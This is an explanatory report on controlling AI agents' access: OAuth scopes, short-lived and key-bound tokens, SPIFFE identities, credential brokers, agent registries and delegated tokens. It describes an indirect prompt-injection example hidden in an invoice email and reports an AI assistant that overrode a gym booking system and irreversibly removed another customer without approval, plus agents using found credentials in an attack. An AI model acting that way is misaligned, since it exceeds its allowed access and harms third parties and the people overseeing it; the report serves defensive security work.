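# Short-lived credentials, agent identities and human owners as controls on AI agents

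## What AI agents are given access to, and what is in dispute

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools with limited human direction. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. A tool is a function that connects the model to something outside it, such as a mailbox, a file store or a payment system. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent security, separates retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something, such as by sending an email, overwriting a file or running a command. Without tools an agent can only write replies, so anything else it does depends on access that somebody gave it or that it obtained in some other way.

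Three controls on AI agents' access have wide support: credentials that expire quickly, a separate identity for each agent, and a named person responsible for it. Security specialists disagree about how far these controls can keep an agent from doing harm. The debate uses a few terms, most of which come up in any ordinary office task.

### An expense claim, step by step

Suppose an employee comes back from a business trip and asks an agent to find the receipts in her mailbox and file an expense claim. Her mail is in Gmail, and her company handles expenses in SAP Concur.

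Before the agent can open a message, Google's servers have to establish who is calling (authentication) and decide what that caller may do (authorization). Both rely on a credential, which is data that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password, key, certificate or token.

The employee could give the agent her password. The agent would then pass every check as if it were her, and could do anything she can do. OAuth 2.0, a standard that Google and SAP Concur use, lets her give an application access without sharing her password. She signs in with the provider directly and approves the actions the application requests. The provider then issues the application an access token, a string of characters that the application attaches to its later requests. SAP Concur's *Getting Started* guide gives the example of a travel app that uses this method to read a traveller's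 bookings without receiving her username or password.

A token has a scope, the set of actions and resources that it permits. Google publishes the scopes for Gmail and advises developers to choose the narrowest one that will do. Five of them matter for the expense agent:

| Gmail scope | What it permits | Use to an expense agent |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | See labels and headers, but not the body of a message | Too little: the amounts are in the body |
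| Read-only | See all messages and settings | Enough to find receipts |
| Send | Send email as the user | Only if the agent has to write to someone |
| Modify | Read, compose and send | More than the task requires |
| Full mailbox | All of this, and permanent deletion | Far more than the task requires |

Google also offers narrower scopes for add-ons, but these work only while the add-on is running or the user is interacting with it, so they do not suit an agent that works alone in the background. The agent therefore gets the read-only scope. Google lists no scope limited to receipts or to mail from airlines and hotels, so an agent that needs six messages can read the entire mailbox, including messages from her doctor, her bank and the personnel department.

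The next check is at the expense system, which does not accept the Gmail token. SAP Concur issues its own one-hour access tokens to three kinds of principal (the party a token represents): a user, an application or a company. The records can later tie the claim to the employee if the token represents the user, or to the software if it represents the application.

Workato's *SAP Concur* documentation, written for customers who use Workato's software to connect business applications, lists one scope for reading expense reports and another for reading and writing them. The agent needs the second. The documentation also offers a longer list to paste in for "full connector functionality", which includes scopes whose names refer to writing users' identity records, something no expense claim requires. Pasting the list saves a few minutes but violates the principle of least privilege, under which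 every caller has only the permissions its task needs.

Once the agent has filed the claim, the employee's manager signs in, and the system checks that she is allowed to approve it. But the *SAP Concur* documentation from Sim, a platform for building agents, describes a tool that approves an expense report as a manager. An agent with both the filing and approval tools could approve its own claims, which would make the manager's check useless.

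A different program copies the approved claims into the company's accounts overnight. It runs without anyone signing in, under a service account, which is an account for software. Service accounts are often shared, long-lived and broad in their permissions. The program has work to do every night, but the employee may travel only four times a year. If the agent can read her mail between trips, it has standing access, meaning permission that stays in force whether or not there is work that requires it.

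### Why static keys were tolerable

A program like the overnight one commonly proves its identity with a static key, which stays the same until someone replaces it. This was never good practice. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn that attackers can steal keys that are static, shared across agents or poorly protected.

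Giving a program more permission than it needed was tolerable because its developers had written out every step in advance. SC Media, a security trade publication, explains that API keys (which let one program call another) come from a setting where people know at deployment which service will make the call and which will receive it. An overnight program's service account may well have permission to delete a ledger, but the program will not do so because its code contains no such instruction. The extra permission goes unused unless an outsider steals the key or takes over the program through a flaw.

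An agent can itself use any surplus permissions it has been given. Kim and colleagues explain the difference from traditional software in terms of workflow, the sequence of actions a system takes. Developers largely fix the workflow of traditional software in advance, whereas an agent can decide its workflow as it runs, based on the task and any text it has taken in. Agents vary in how much of the workflow they decide. Some follow a sequence set by their developers and use the model only within each step, so they remain fairly close to conventional software. In the most flexible agents, the model chooses the sequence, and an email or web page that the developers never saw may prompt the agent to use any permission it holds.

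SC Media gives the example of an agent that processes expense reports with static keys to the expense system, the approval workflow and the accounting database. The agent can use every function those keys cover, whichever claim it is working on. The log records that the agent's service account called the expense system but not whose claim prompted the call, so an investigator cannot trace the action back to a person or a purpose.

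Least privilege also becomes harder to apply. A developer can read the code of the overnight program and list the permissions it uses, but no such list exists for an agent until it has acted. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference programme for Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST has used them to plan a demonstration project.

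In the meantime, organisations have to estimate how much access an agent needs, and the six agencies observe that they often grant too much. The agencies' guidance gives an invented example. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every recorded action.

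### Prompt injection

An attacker may not need to compromise a tool, because text that an agent reads can make it follow someone else's instructions. This is called prompt injection. Kim and colleagues call it indirect when the attacker plants the text in a web page or document that the agent will later retrieve, and direct when the attacker can add to the user's own input. The expense agent is open to indirect injection because anyone who knows the employee's address can send her an email. An attacker could send an invoice containing an instruction, in white type, to forward last month's correspondence to an outside address.

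The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and many security professionals thought the problem was similar to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep user input separate from the command, so the database never runs that input as a command. An LLM has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all of it. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to their instructions or by marking outside material as data. But David C thinks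 prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that designers should limit what a manipulated model can do.

If the invoice contains an injected instruction to forward something by email, an agent with Gmail's modify scope can carry it out, but one with the read-only scope cannot. Even the read-only agent has permission to write expense claims, though, and an attacker could inject an instruction to write a false one.

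David C commends a rule that came out of an online exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This rule would prevent the expense agent from doing its job, which is to read outsiders' emails and file claims based on them. A stranger who sends an email has no right to file claims in the employee's name, so an agent that has just read that email would have no right to either. Someone would have to split the work, for instance by having the employee confirm each claim before it is filed.

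AI agents can also cause harm without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. Without the user's approval, the assistant made changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Directorate does not mention any injected text, and the assistant was pursuing its user's request.

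### The three controls, and the disagreement over them

A short-lived credential expires after minutes or hours, so neither a thief nor an agent that no longer needs it can use it for long. An agent identity gives an agent its own record and way to prove its identity, separate from those of its user and other agents, so administrators can set that agent's permissions, read its log entries and shut it off individually. An owner is the named person accountable for an agent's purpose, access and continued operation.

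One side holds that most agent failures are failures of identity and access. On this view, the agent had more permission than its job required, shared a key with other software, or kept running after everyone had forgotten it, and sound administration would have prevented the harm. The other side holds that an agent can do harm with valid access, or can obtain access that nobody gave it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents found working credentials for the AI company Hugging Face and used them in an attack on it, as Biometric Update reported in *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Both sides want short-lived credentials, agent identities and human owners, but they disagree about how far these controls can be relied on.

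Much of the argument comes from vendors. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security*, which summarises coverage of an event held by the identity vendor SailPoint, presents the identity-first programme of granting access only when it is needed instead of through standing privileges, giving every agent a human owner, and placing controls outside the agent. Ben Hanson of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, told the Black Hat conference in August 2026 that specialists in agent security are right to talk about "least agency" instead of least privilege. According to SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026), he compared privilege to a volume knob and said that agency has many separate settings, including what the agent is trying to do and what information shapes its decisions.

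The dispute does not divide neatly by type of vendor, however. Delinea sells access control, yet SC Media's *Frank Vukovits on how Delinea delivers runtime authorization for AI agents*, the description of a segment that Delinea sponsored, presents the problem as "agents with legitimate credentials taking actions no one authorized". Delinea's answer is to check each action before it runs, which is still authorization but much finer-grained than a check at sign-in. Amanda Walker of Google also took a middle position at a software conference, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). She treated agents as an insider risk that operates at machine speed, and recommended combining identity and credential measures with containment.

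## Short-lived credentials: how they are issued, used and expire

Unlike a static key, a short-lived credential soon stops working for a thief who has copied it. But a program that uses short-lived credentials needs a new one every few minutes or hours, and has to prove its identity each time it requests one. If it did this with a stored password, a thief could steal the password and use it to get new credentials, so the short lifetimes would add very little protection.

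Workload identity avoids stored passwords by giving software an identity based on where and how it runs. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for this, and SPIRE is a program that implements it. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources on agent identity and judged SPIFFE, together with a closely related standard, the most mature option for authenticating agents. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE and SPIRE among the standards that NIST is considering for its demonstration project.

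### How a running agent gets a credential

Suppose the company runs its expense agent on a machine it rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS). SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* uses an AWS machine to illustrate the steps.

An administrator first registers the agent with the SPIRE server, which issues credentials. The registration entry gives the agent a name, such as spiffe://example.org/expense-agent, and lists the properties a process must have to receive that name. These might include the group of machines it runs on, the user account it runs under and the location of its program file. The server later checks processes against this entry before issuing credentials, so a careless entry weakens every step that follows. If it lists only the user account, any program running under that account can obtain the agent's identity.

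The issuer then has to identify the machine. Each machine runs a small helper program, which the documentation calls the SPIRE Agent (it is not an AI agent). When the helper starts, it gets an identity document for the machine from AWS and sends it to the issuer. The issuer checks with AWS whether the document is valid and, if it is, issues the helper a credential. Because AWS confirms the machine's identity, nobody has to store a password on the machine.

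A machine without a cloud provider to confirm its identity can use a special chip or an existing certificate instead. An administrator can also give the helper a join token, which works only once. An unused token expires after ten minutes by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*.

When the expense agent starts, it requests its identity from the helper without presenting a secret. The helper queries the operating system to identify the calling process, looks up that process's properties and compares them with the registration entries. If they match, the helper returns a signed identity document. The exchange takes place on one machine because the helper has already collected the documents it may need from the issuer.

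This procedure proves which process is calling, but not what the process will do next. Otsuka and colleagues describe this limit as authenticating the container and not the content. If the expense agent follows an instruction injected into an email, it still runs under the same account from the same file, so the helper will keep issuing its documents.

### What a token contains, and what the service checks

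A SPIFFE identity document may be a certificate, which a program uses to open an encrypted connection, or a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed text that it attaches to a request. axess' *Inbound*, the documentation for a piece of software that checks these tokens, gives an example with six fields:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (iss) | spire.prod.example.com | The server that signed the token |
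| Subject (sub) | spiffe://prod.example.com/svc/billing | The program it belongs to, here a billing service |
| Audience (aud) | api.example.com | The service that may accept it |
| Issued at (iat) | 1735686000 | 11 pm UTC on 31 December 2024, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| Expiry (exp) | 1735689600 | Midnight, one hour later |
| Token ID (jti) | f47ac10b-58cc-4372-a567-0e02b2c3d479 | A unique number that helps investigators match log entries |

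Anyone who gets hold of the token can read these fields. The issuer calculates a signature from the contents with a private key, and the service checks it with the matching public key. If a thief changes any field, such as the expiry, the signature no longer matches and the service rejects the token.

Under SPIFFE's *JWT-SVID* specification for these tokens, the service must first check that the signing method is on an approved list, because the freedom earlier JWT software allowed in choosing a method led to a series of vulnerabilities. The service then verifies the signature, looks for its own name in the audience field, and compares the expiry with the current time, allowing for small differences between clocks. It must reject a token that fails any of these checks or has no audience or expiry.

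The audience check prevents a service that receives a token from using it at services the token doesn't name. If the expense agent's token named both a mail service and an expense service, an attacker who controlled the mail service could send the token to the expense service and pose as the agent. SPIFFE therefore strongly recommends one audience per token.

The example has no scope, because a SPIFFE document identifies the caller but doesn't specify what the caller may do. A service can keep its own list of what each named program may do, or the agent can exchange its identity document for a credential that carries permissions. The large cloud providers all offer some form of this exchange. At AWS, a program presents a token from an issuer that the company has configured AWS to trust, and receives temporary credentials for a role, which is a named set of permissions. To get narrower permissions,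 the program can include a policy in its request, and the credentials then permit only what both the role and the policy allow.

Google's version ends with an OAuth access token, the same kind an application receives when an employee approves access to her mailbox. Google Cloud's *Token types* shows the contents of several such tokens, including their scope, audience and expiry. The service checks the scope last and refuses any request outside it.

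A service can check a signed token without contacting the issuer. According to AARC's *Recommendations for token lifetimes*, guidance for research organisations that share data, this reduces the load on the issuer and lets services work without a connection to it. The guidance also warns that such tokens may be impossible to revoke, since a service that never contacts the issuer will not learn that the issuer has withdrawn a token. Google's service account tokens and the tokens it issues to AI agents cannot be revoked and remain valid until they expire. Expiry requires no message to anyone, so the token in the example stops passing the check at midnight.

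### How long the credentials last

Most providers' credentials last about an hour by default, and customers can change the lifetime within limits. The figures below come from SPIFFE, AWS (including *AssumeRole*), Google Cloud and Microsoft's documentation for its identity service, Entra ID. Microsoft's default comes from Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure AD Access Token Lifetimes and Long-running PowerShell Scripts* (2023), which uses Entra ID's older name, Azure AD.

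| Credential | Default life | Range a customer can set |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRE identity certificate | 1 hour | Up to the administrator |
| SPIRE identity token (JWT) | 5 minutes | Up to the administrator |
| AWS role credentials | 1 hour | 15 minutes to 12 hours |
| AWS temporary credentials for a user account | 12 hours | 15 minutes to 36 hours |
| Google Cloud service account token | 1 hour | 5 minutes to 12 hours |
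| Google Cloud agent identity token | 1 hour | Shorter if tied to a certificate that is about to expire |
| Microsoft access token | 60 to 90 minutes | 10 minutes to 1 day |

Providers place some limits on longer-lived credentials. Google issues service account tokens that last more than an hour only if an administrator has changed a setting to allow it. AWS limits credentials to one hour when a program uses one role to assume another, even if the role's maximum is longer.

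Still, a credential described as "short-lived" can last more than a day. The SPIFFE specification urges issuers to keep token lifetimes as short as they reasonably can but sets no upper limit. Defakto's *JWT-SVID Customization*, a guide to a commercial SPIFFE product, shows customers how to set a 12-hour lifetime for the type of token that SPIRE issues for five minutes. Microsoft's tokens can last up to 28 hours in applications that support continuous access evaluation, which lets a service challenge a token before it expires. A company has to check the token lifetimes in its own settings to know how exposed it is.

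### Tying a token to a key

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A bound token works only for a caller that can also prove it holds a particular private key. The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key, and the issuer writes the public key, or a fingerprint of it, into the token. On each use, the agent signs something with the private key, and the service checks that signature against the token. Someone who finds the token in a log file cannot use it, because the log does not contain the private key.

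Two OAuth standards describe ways to tie a token to the agent it was issued to. RFC 8705 uses mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends present certificates. The token contains a fingerprint of the agent's certificate, and the service compares it with the certificate on the connection. Under RFC 9449, known as DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), the agent signs a small proof for each request, containing the request's type and destination address, and sends it with the token.

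Google offers the mutual TLS method as an option for AI agents running on its cloud. An agent can ask for an access token tied to its certificate, and Google then accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate.

SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID*, a newer specification that is still in development, requires binding. Its example token lasts an hour and includes the holder's public key. The specification forbids an audience field in the token and puts the intended recipient in the proof instead. Services must refuse any token that arrives without a proof.

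An attacker who intercepts a whole request gets both the token and the proof. If the proof names only the recipient, the attacker can attach it to a different request to the same service. SPIFFE recommends tying the proof to one action and its details, and making it expire within seconds if network delays and clock differences permit. A proof for filing one claim of £240 would then be useless for filing another of £2,400. The service can also refuse to accept any proof twice, but it then has to keep a record of the proofs it has seen.

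Binding a token to a private key makes a short lifetime less important. SPIFFE recommends lifetimes of seconds to a few minutes for bearer tokens and considers minutes to hours acceptable for bound ones. Binding doesn't help if the thief also gets the private key. An intruder who can read the agent's memory or files may find both, in which case the token's lifetime again limits the damage.

### Credential brokers

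A broker is a service that sits between agents and credential issuers and selects which credential an agent gets for its current job. *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, describes one broker design in detail. The design is Artis's own, and the article reports no trials of it.

In Artis's scheme, each application has a ceiling, the widest permissions it may grant. When the program that coordinates agents starts one for a task, it requests the permissions the agent needs from the broker. The broker checks the request against the ceiling and issues a token for that task. The token lasts five minutes and is bound to a key that the agent holds. If the task takes longer, the agent can renew the token a limited number of times, for the same permissions or fewer, and the broker logs every renewal. The broker can cancel a single token,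 or all the tokens belonging to an agent, a task or a chain of agents. Artis says that a cancellation takes effect everywhere in under 30 seconds.

However, the broker enforces only an upper limit on permissions. The coordinating program specifies which permissions the task needs, and if its developers always request the maximum, the broker will issue broad tokens every five minutes.

Artis's agents hold their own tokens, which creates a risk that ordinary software does not have. An agent consists of a model and a conventional program that carries out the model's tool calls. If the token appears in the text the model reads, an injected instruction can get the model to copy it into an email or a web request. A commentary in SC Media lists this as one way agents' credentials leak.

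Another kind of broker never gives the model the credential, so an attacker cannot trick the model into revealing it. The agent sends its request without the credential to a proxy, a program that forwards requests. The proxy identifies the agent, for example by its SPIFFE certificate, and checks that the agent may contact the requested service. It then attaches the credential, forwards the request and returns only the reply to the agent.

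An attacker who controls the model can still send harmful requests through the proxy, which will attach a valid token to any request its rules allow. The attacker can no longer steal the credential and use it from another computer, after the agent has stopped, or on services the proxy blocks. However, the proxy now holds the credentials of all the company's agents, so the company has to defend it accordingly.

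### What expiry buys against theft

The benefit of a short credential life depends on how long a theft goes unnoticed. Let L be the credential's life and D the time from its theft until somebody revokes it. If the thief copies it at a random moment in its life, the time left before it expires is equally likely to be anything between zero and L, with an average of L/2. The thief can use the credential for that time or for D, whichever is shorter.

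If D is at least as long as L, the credential always expires before anyone revokes it, and the expected exposure is L/2.

If D is shorter than L, there are two possibilities. With probability (L − D)/L, more than D remains at the moment of the theft, and the thief has the full time D. With probability D/L, less than D remains, and the thief has D/2 on average. Together these give

expected exposure = D × (L − D)/L + (D/2) × (D/L) = D − D²/(2L).

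Take a theft that the company discovers and deals with after three days. For a key that lasts 90 days, the expected exposure is 3 − 9/180 = 2.95 days. For a 15-minute token it is 7.5 minutes, which is less by a factor of more than 500. The gain shrinks if the company can react within ten minutes:

| Life of the credential | Expected exposure if revoked after 3 days | Expected exposure if revoked after 10 minutes |
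|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2.95 days | 10 minutes |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 9.9 minutes |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 9.2 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Short lifetimes therefore help most where a company is slow to notice thefts or cannot revoke the credentials it has issued. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* rules out extending one-hour tokens for individual applications, on the grounds that the ministry could not cut off a thief who stole an eight-hour token. By the formula, an extension to eight hours would have raised the expected exposure from half an hour to four hours.

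The calculation assumes that the thief cannot renew the credential, but a thief often can. Google Cloud warns developers that its command-line tool stores two tokens on their computer after sign-in. The access token lasts an hour, but the long-lived refresh token can obtain new ones. A thief who copies the disk gets both, so the one-hour limit makes no difference. An intruder who can run code as the agent can also renew its credential, because the SPIRE helper will recognise the process as the agent's and supply a new document each time the old one expires. In either case, the exposure no longer depends on L and lasts until somebody finds the intrusion.

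Assuming that a token is stolen at a random moment also understates the risk, because a thief who watches for new tokens can take each one as it appears and have nearly all of L to use it. Time is only a rough measure of harm, since a program can copy much of a mailbox in seven minutes.

Artis offers a more dramatic figure for the exposure created by leaving tokens valid after a task is done. He imagines 100 agents that finish tasks in two minutes but hold 15-minute tokens. With 1,000 rounds of tasks a day, he calculates 21,666 agent-hours a day in which a stolen token would still work after the task is over. But only 720 two-minute rounds fit in a day, which lowers the total to 15,600. Even the corrected figure measures only the time in which a theft would be possible. Estimating the harm to expect would also require knowing how often thieves get hold of such tokens.

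According to the commentary in SC Media, developers exposed 29 million secrets in 2025 in public commits on GitHub, a site where they store and share code, and leaks of credentials for AI services rose by 81 per cent from the year before. To put a realistic D into the formula, a company would also need to know how many of the keys still worked when a stranger found them and how soon anyone misused them, which these counts don't cover. If a key is in public view and nobody is watching for it, D is limited only by the key's expiry. A 90-day key then gives a thief 45 days on average, and a key without an expiry date works until someone replaces it.

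### What short lives cost

A program with a static key does not need the issuer once it has the key, but one that uses 15-minute tokens has to reach the issuer at least four times an hour, or 8,640 times over the life of a 90-day key. If the issuer fails, the program that uses tokens loses access when its current token expires.

Shortening a token's lifetime, L, therefore reduces how long the rightful user can keep working during an outage in the same proportion as it reduces how long a thief can use the token. An agent that renews its token only at the last moment has L/2 left on average when an outage begins, which is also the average time a thief can use a stolen token. Renewing halfway through the token's life guarantees at least L/2, but that is only seven and a half minutes for a 15-minute token.

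Providers deal with this partly by running spare issuers. AWS lets customers switch to an issuer in another region if the usual one stops responding, and Google Cloud's *Tokens overview* recommends the one of its two token servers that is present in every region. Other providers let tokens last longer. When a program on Microsoft's cloud uses a managed identity, an account that the cloud manages for it, Microsoft caches the tokens for around 24 hours. *Token expiry best practice in always on azure function* (Mathur, 2024), a Microsoft employee's answer on the company's question-and-answer site, gives performance and resilience as the reasons. Those programs can keep working through a long outage, but a thief who steals one of their tokens may have most of a day to use it.

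The issuer's own certificate can also expire. Encryption Consulting, which sells certificate-tracking software, warns that when this happens to a SPIRE server, the server stops issuing identity documents and authentication fails in every service that depends on them. Heavy demand can also strain an issuer, so Microsoft varies the life of its tokens between 60 and 90 minutes to keep programs from all requesting new ones at once, and SPIRE by default limits each network address to 500 signing requests a second.

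A long task can fail when its token expires partway through. Office 365 for IT Pros describes a reader's script that had been fetching data from Microsoft for about an hour when its token expired. The next request returned an error because the script had no code to renew the token. An AI agent that works for several hours will face the same problem many times, perhaps after changing one system and before making the matching change in another. Its developers have to make sure it can renew its token, and can resume a half-finished task when renewal fails.

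Some software cannot use short-lived credentials. enclaive, a vendor whose product stores and issues credentials, notes that only some client programs support Google's OAuth tokens, while most can use a static service account key. Creating a new static key for every task is not much of a remedy, because Google allows only ten keys per service account. A proxy that holds the static key for the agent and replaces it on a schedule at least keeps the key away from the model. Many companies do not do even this. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6 per cent for organisations that run their agents on shared API keys.

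Finally, short-lived credentials make the issuer a much more valuable target. A SPIRE server signs the identity documents of every program in its domain, by default with a certificate that it generates itself. An attacker who obtains the private key for that certificate can forge a token in any program's name, with any expiry, and services will accept it because the signature is genuine. Short token lifetimes don't limit this attack, because the attacker's forgeries work for as long as services trust the signing key. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved forged tokens. Booth and colleagues plan to apply separate NIST guidelines on token forgery and theft to AI agents.

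SPIRE limits this exposure by making the signing key expire too, after 24 hours by default. Administrators can choose where to keep the key. A key held in memory disappears when the server stops, whereas one stored on disk may end up in a backup. SPIRE can instead use a key service run by AWS or by the software company HashiCorp. Encryption Consulting recommends a hardware security module, a device that produces signatures without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the server could still use the device to sign false documents, but only until administrators shut them out.

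## Agent identities: telling one agent from another and from its user

A short lifetime limits how long a token works but doesn't identify who used it. If ten agents share an account, the log cannot show which one made a strange payment, even if every token expired within 15 minutes. Tracing the payment to one agent requires a separate identity for each.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, recommends treating agents as "first-class entities". Each agent would have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and be linked to the user or system that operates it.

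### What an agent identity consists of

An agent identity has four parts: an identifier, a means of proof, an entry in a registry, and a way to revoke it without affecting anyone else. For the expense agent of the earlier sections, they might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | spiffe://example.org/expense-agent |
| Means of proof | A one-hour certificate from the company's SPIRE server |
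| Registry: purpose | File travel claims for employees who ask |
| Registry: model | Provider, name and version |
| Registry: host | The company's AWS account |
| Registry: owner | The head of travel administration |
| Registry: permitted tools | Read receipts, write claims |
| Revocation | A switch that disables this entry and no other |

An identifier is of little use on its own. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard for connecting models to tools, had no authentication in its first design. It later let any client program register itself with a server and receive an identifier automatically. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the online sign-in standards body OpenID Foundation, warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer or organisation. Blocking one of them achieves little, because the same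 program can register again. One proposed remedy is for each client to publish a description of itself at a web address, so that the server at least knows who controls the address.

Companies can already keep staff accounts consistent across applications with a protocol called the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM). When someone joins, changes jobs or leaves, SCIM creates, changes or removes their account in each application. A draft by Mark Wahl adds a record type for agents that includes their attributes, owners and group memberships. A company could then retire an expense agent by deleting it once from its central directory, and SCIM would pass the deletion on to every connected application.

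South distinguishes removing an agent's registration from revoking its credential. If an administrator cancels the expense agent's current token but leaves its registration in place, the agent (or an intruder running as the agent) can request another token. Removing the registration prevents this, as long as no application has kept its own copy of the agent's permissions.

A registry also lists only the agents that people register. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that many employees run agents on their own computers, under their own accounts, which makes a central registry hard to maintain. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security vendor, advises companies to record every agent's owner, access and model. A company can do this easily for agents that its staff deploy through a central platform, but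 it has to search for the rest.

### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

An agent without its own identity usually works through a shared service account or its user's login, both of which are quick to set up.

| | Shared service account | The user's login | Separate agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The log shows the account, whichever program used it | The log shows the employee, whether she or the agent acted | The log shows the agent |
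| Scope | Everything that any program on the account needs | Everything the employee may do | What this agent needs |
| Revocation | Stops every program on the account | Disrupts the employee's own work | Stops this agent |

A shared account accumulates permissions as more programs use it. If five agents each need four permissions and none overlap, the account needs 20, and every agent has five times as many permissions as it needs. Administrators also hesitate to disable such an account, because they may not know what else will stop working.

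Letting an agent borrow an employee's login creates a different problem, which Fisher and Galluzzo describe in terms of non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out a transaction so that they cannot later deny it. If a false claim is filed under her login, she can plausibly blame the agent, whether or not she filed it herself. Banks and hospitals depend on being able to prove who acted. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that he "would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles", according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*.

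When an agent operates a web browser, it is hard to avoid having it use the user's login. The agent clicks the same buttons as the user, in a session where the user has already signed in, so the website has almost no way to tell the two apart. Web Bot Auth, a proposal before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, would let an agent sign its web requests cryptographically. The signature identifies the platform that runs the agent, but it doesn't show that a particular user gave the agent permission to do anything in her account.

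Giving an agent its own identity immediately makes it easier to trace actions to that agent and revoke its access, but it limits what the agent can do only if someone also narrows its permissions. If a company gives ten agents separate names but the same administrator role, it can tell which agent deleted a ledger, but all ten still have permission to delete one.

### Delegation and impersonation

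An agent that works for a user needs some of the user's authority. With impersonation, the agent uses the user's credentials or a token that contains only the user's name, so a service cannot tell that an agent is involved. With delegation, the agent acts for the user under its own identity, and the token contains both the user's name and the agent's.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines authenticated delegation as letting an outside party verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions it needs for specific actions. The paper proposes a signed credential that contains the agent's identity and properties, information about the user, and the permissions with their limits. The credential builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the sign-in standard based on OAuth.

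The credential includes the agent's properties because the service may need them. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent signs in to a patient portal with the doctor's basic credentials. The portal gives the agent a full record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes and adds a routine caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had stated this limitation, the portal could have requested human review of the video, provided someone had written a rule for agents that cannot watch video.

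They also suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for work and private life, so that services can refuse to let it use work documents for a personal form. Both examples illustrate the design, and neither has been tested in a trial.

### One claim, two agents

Suppose the company keeps receipts and claims in an internal expense service, and runs an authorization server that issues tokens for that service. The employee can read her receipts and write claims. She also manages a team, so she can approve other people's claims. Her expense agent will pass the task of reading 40 receipts to a second agent, the receipt agent.

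To authorize the expense agent, the employee signs in and sees a page that names the agent and lists two permissions, reading receipts and writing claims. When she approves, the server issues the agent a token with her as the subject and the agent as the actor. The agent never receives her login token, which would also let it approve claims. An IETF draft, *OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users*, proposes this kind of flow.

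**The expense agent requests a token for the receipt agent.** It uses OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693. The request contains two tokens. The "subject token" is the expense agent's own and shows whose authority it is passing on. The "actor token" proves the receipt agent's identity and could be a SPIFFE document. The request also specifies permission to read receipts.

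**The server issues the second token.** It checks both tokens, then checks whether its policy allows the expense agent to delegate to the receipt agent. The two access tokens now compare as follows:

| Field | Expense agent's token | Receipt agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (sub) | employee-417 | employee-417 |
| Actor (act) | expense-agent | receipt-agent, then expense-agent |
| Audience (aud) | expenses.example.org | expenses.example.org |
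| Scope | receipts:read claims:write | receipts:read |
| Expiry (exp) | 10:15 | 10:07 |

In the second token, the actor field holds one record inside another: `{"sub": "receipt-agent", "act": {"sub": "expense-agent"}}`. The current actor is in the outermost record, and each earlier actor is one layer further in.

The receipt agent presents its token to the expense service, reads the receipts and returns the totals. The expense agent uses its own token to write the claim.

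The server can calculate the second token's scope as the overlap of three sets:

scope granted = scope requested ∩ scope of the subject token ∩ scope allowed to the receiving agent.

The result can never contain a permission that the subject token lacked, so the scope stays the same or shrinks at each step. If an injected instruction makes the expense agent request claim-approval permission for the receipt agent, the server will leave that permission out because the expense agent doesn't have it.

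RFC 8693 doesn't impose this rule, however. It lets the requester name a scope and leaves the decision to the server's policy. A badly configured server might issue a token for everything the receipt agent is ever allowed to do, including permissions that the employee never approved. The company has to configure and test this limit itself.

The standard also requires services to base access decisions on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. If the company wants to bar a certain agent from every position in a chain, the authorization server has to enforce that when it issues the token.

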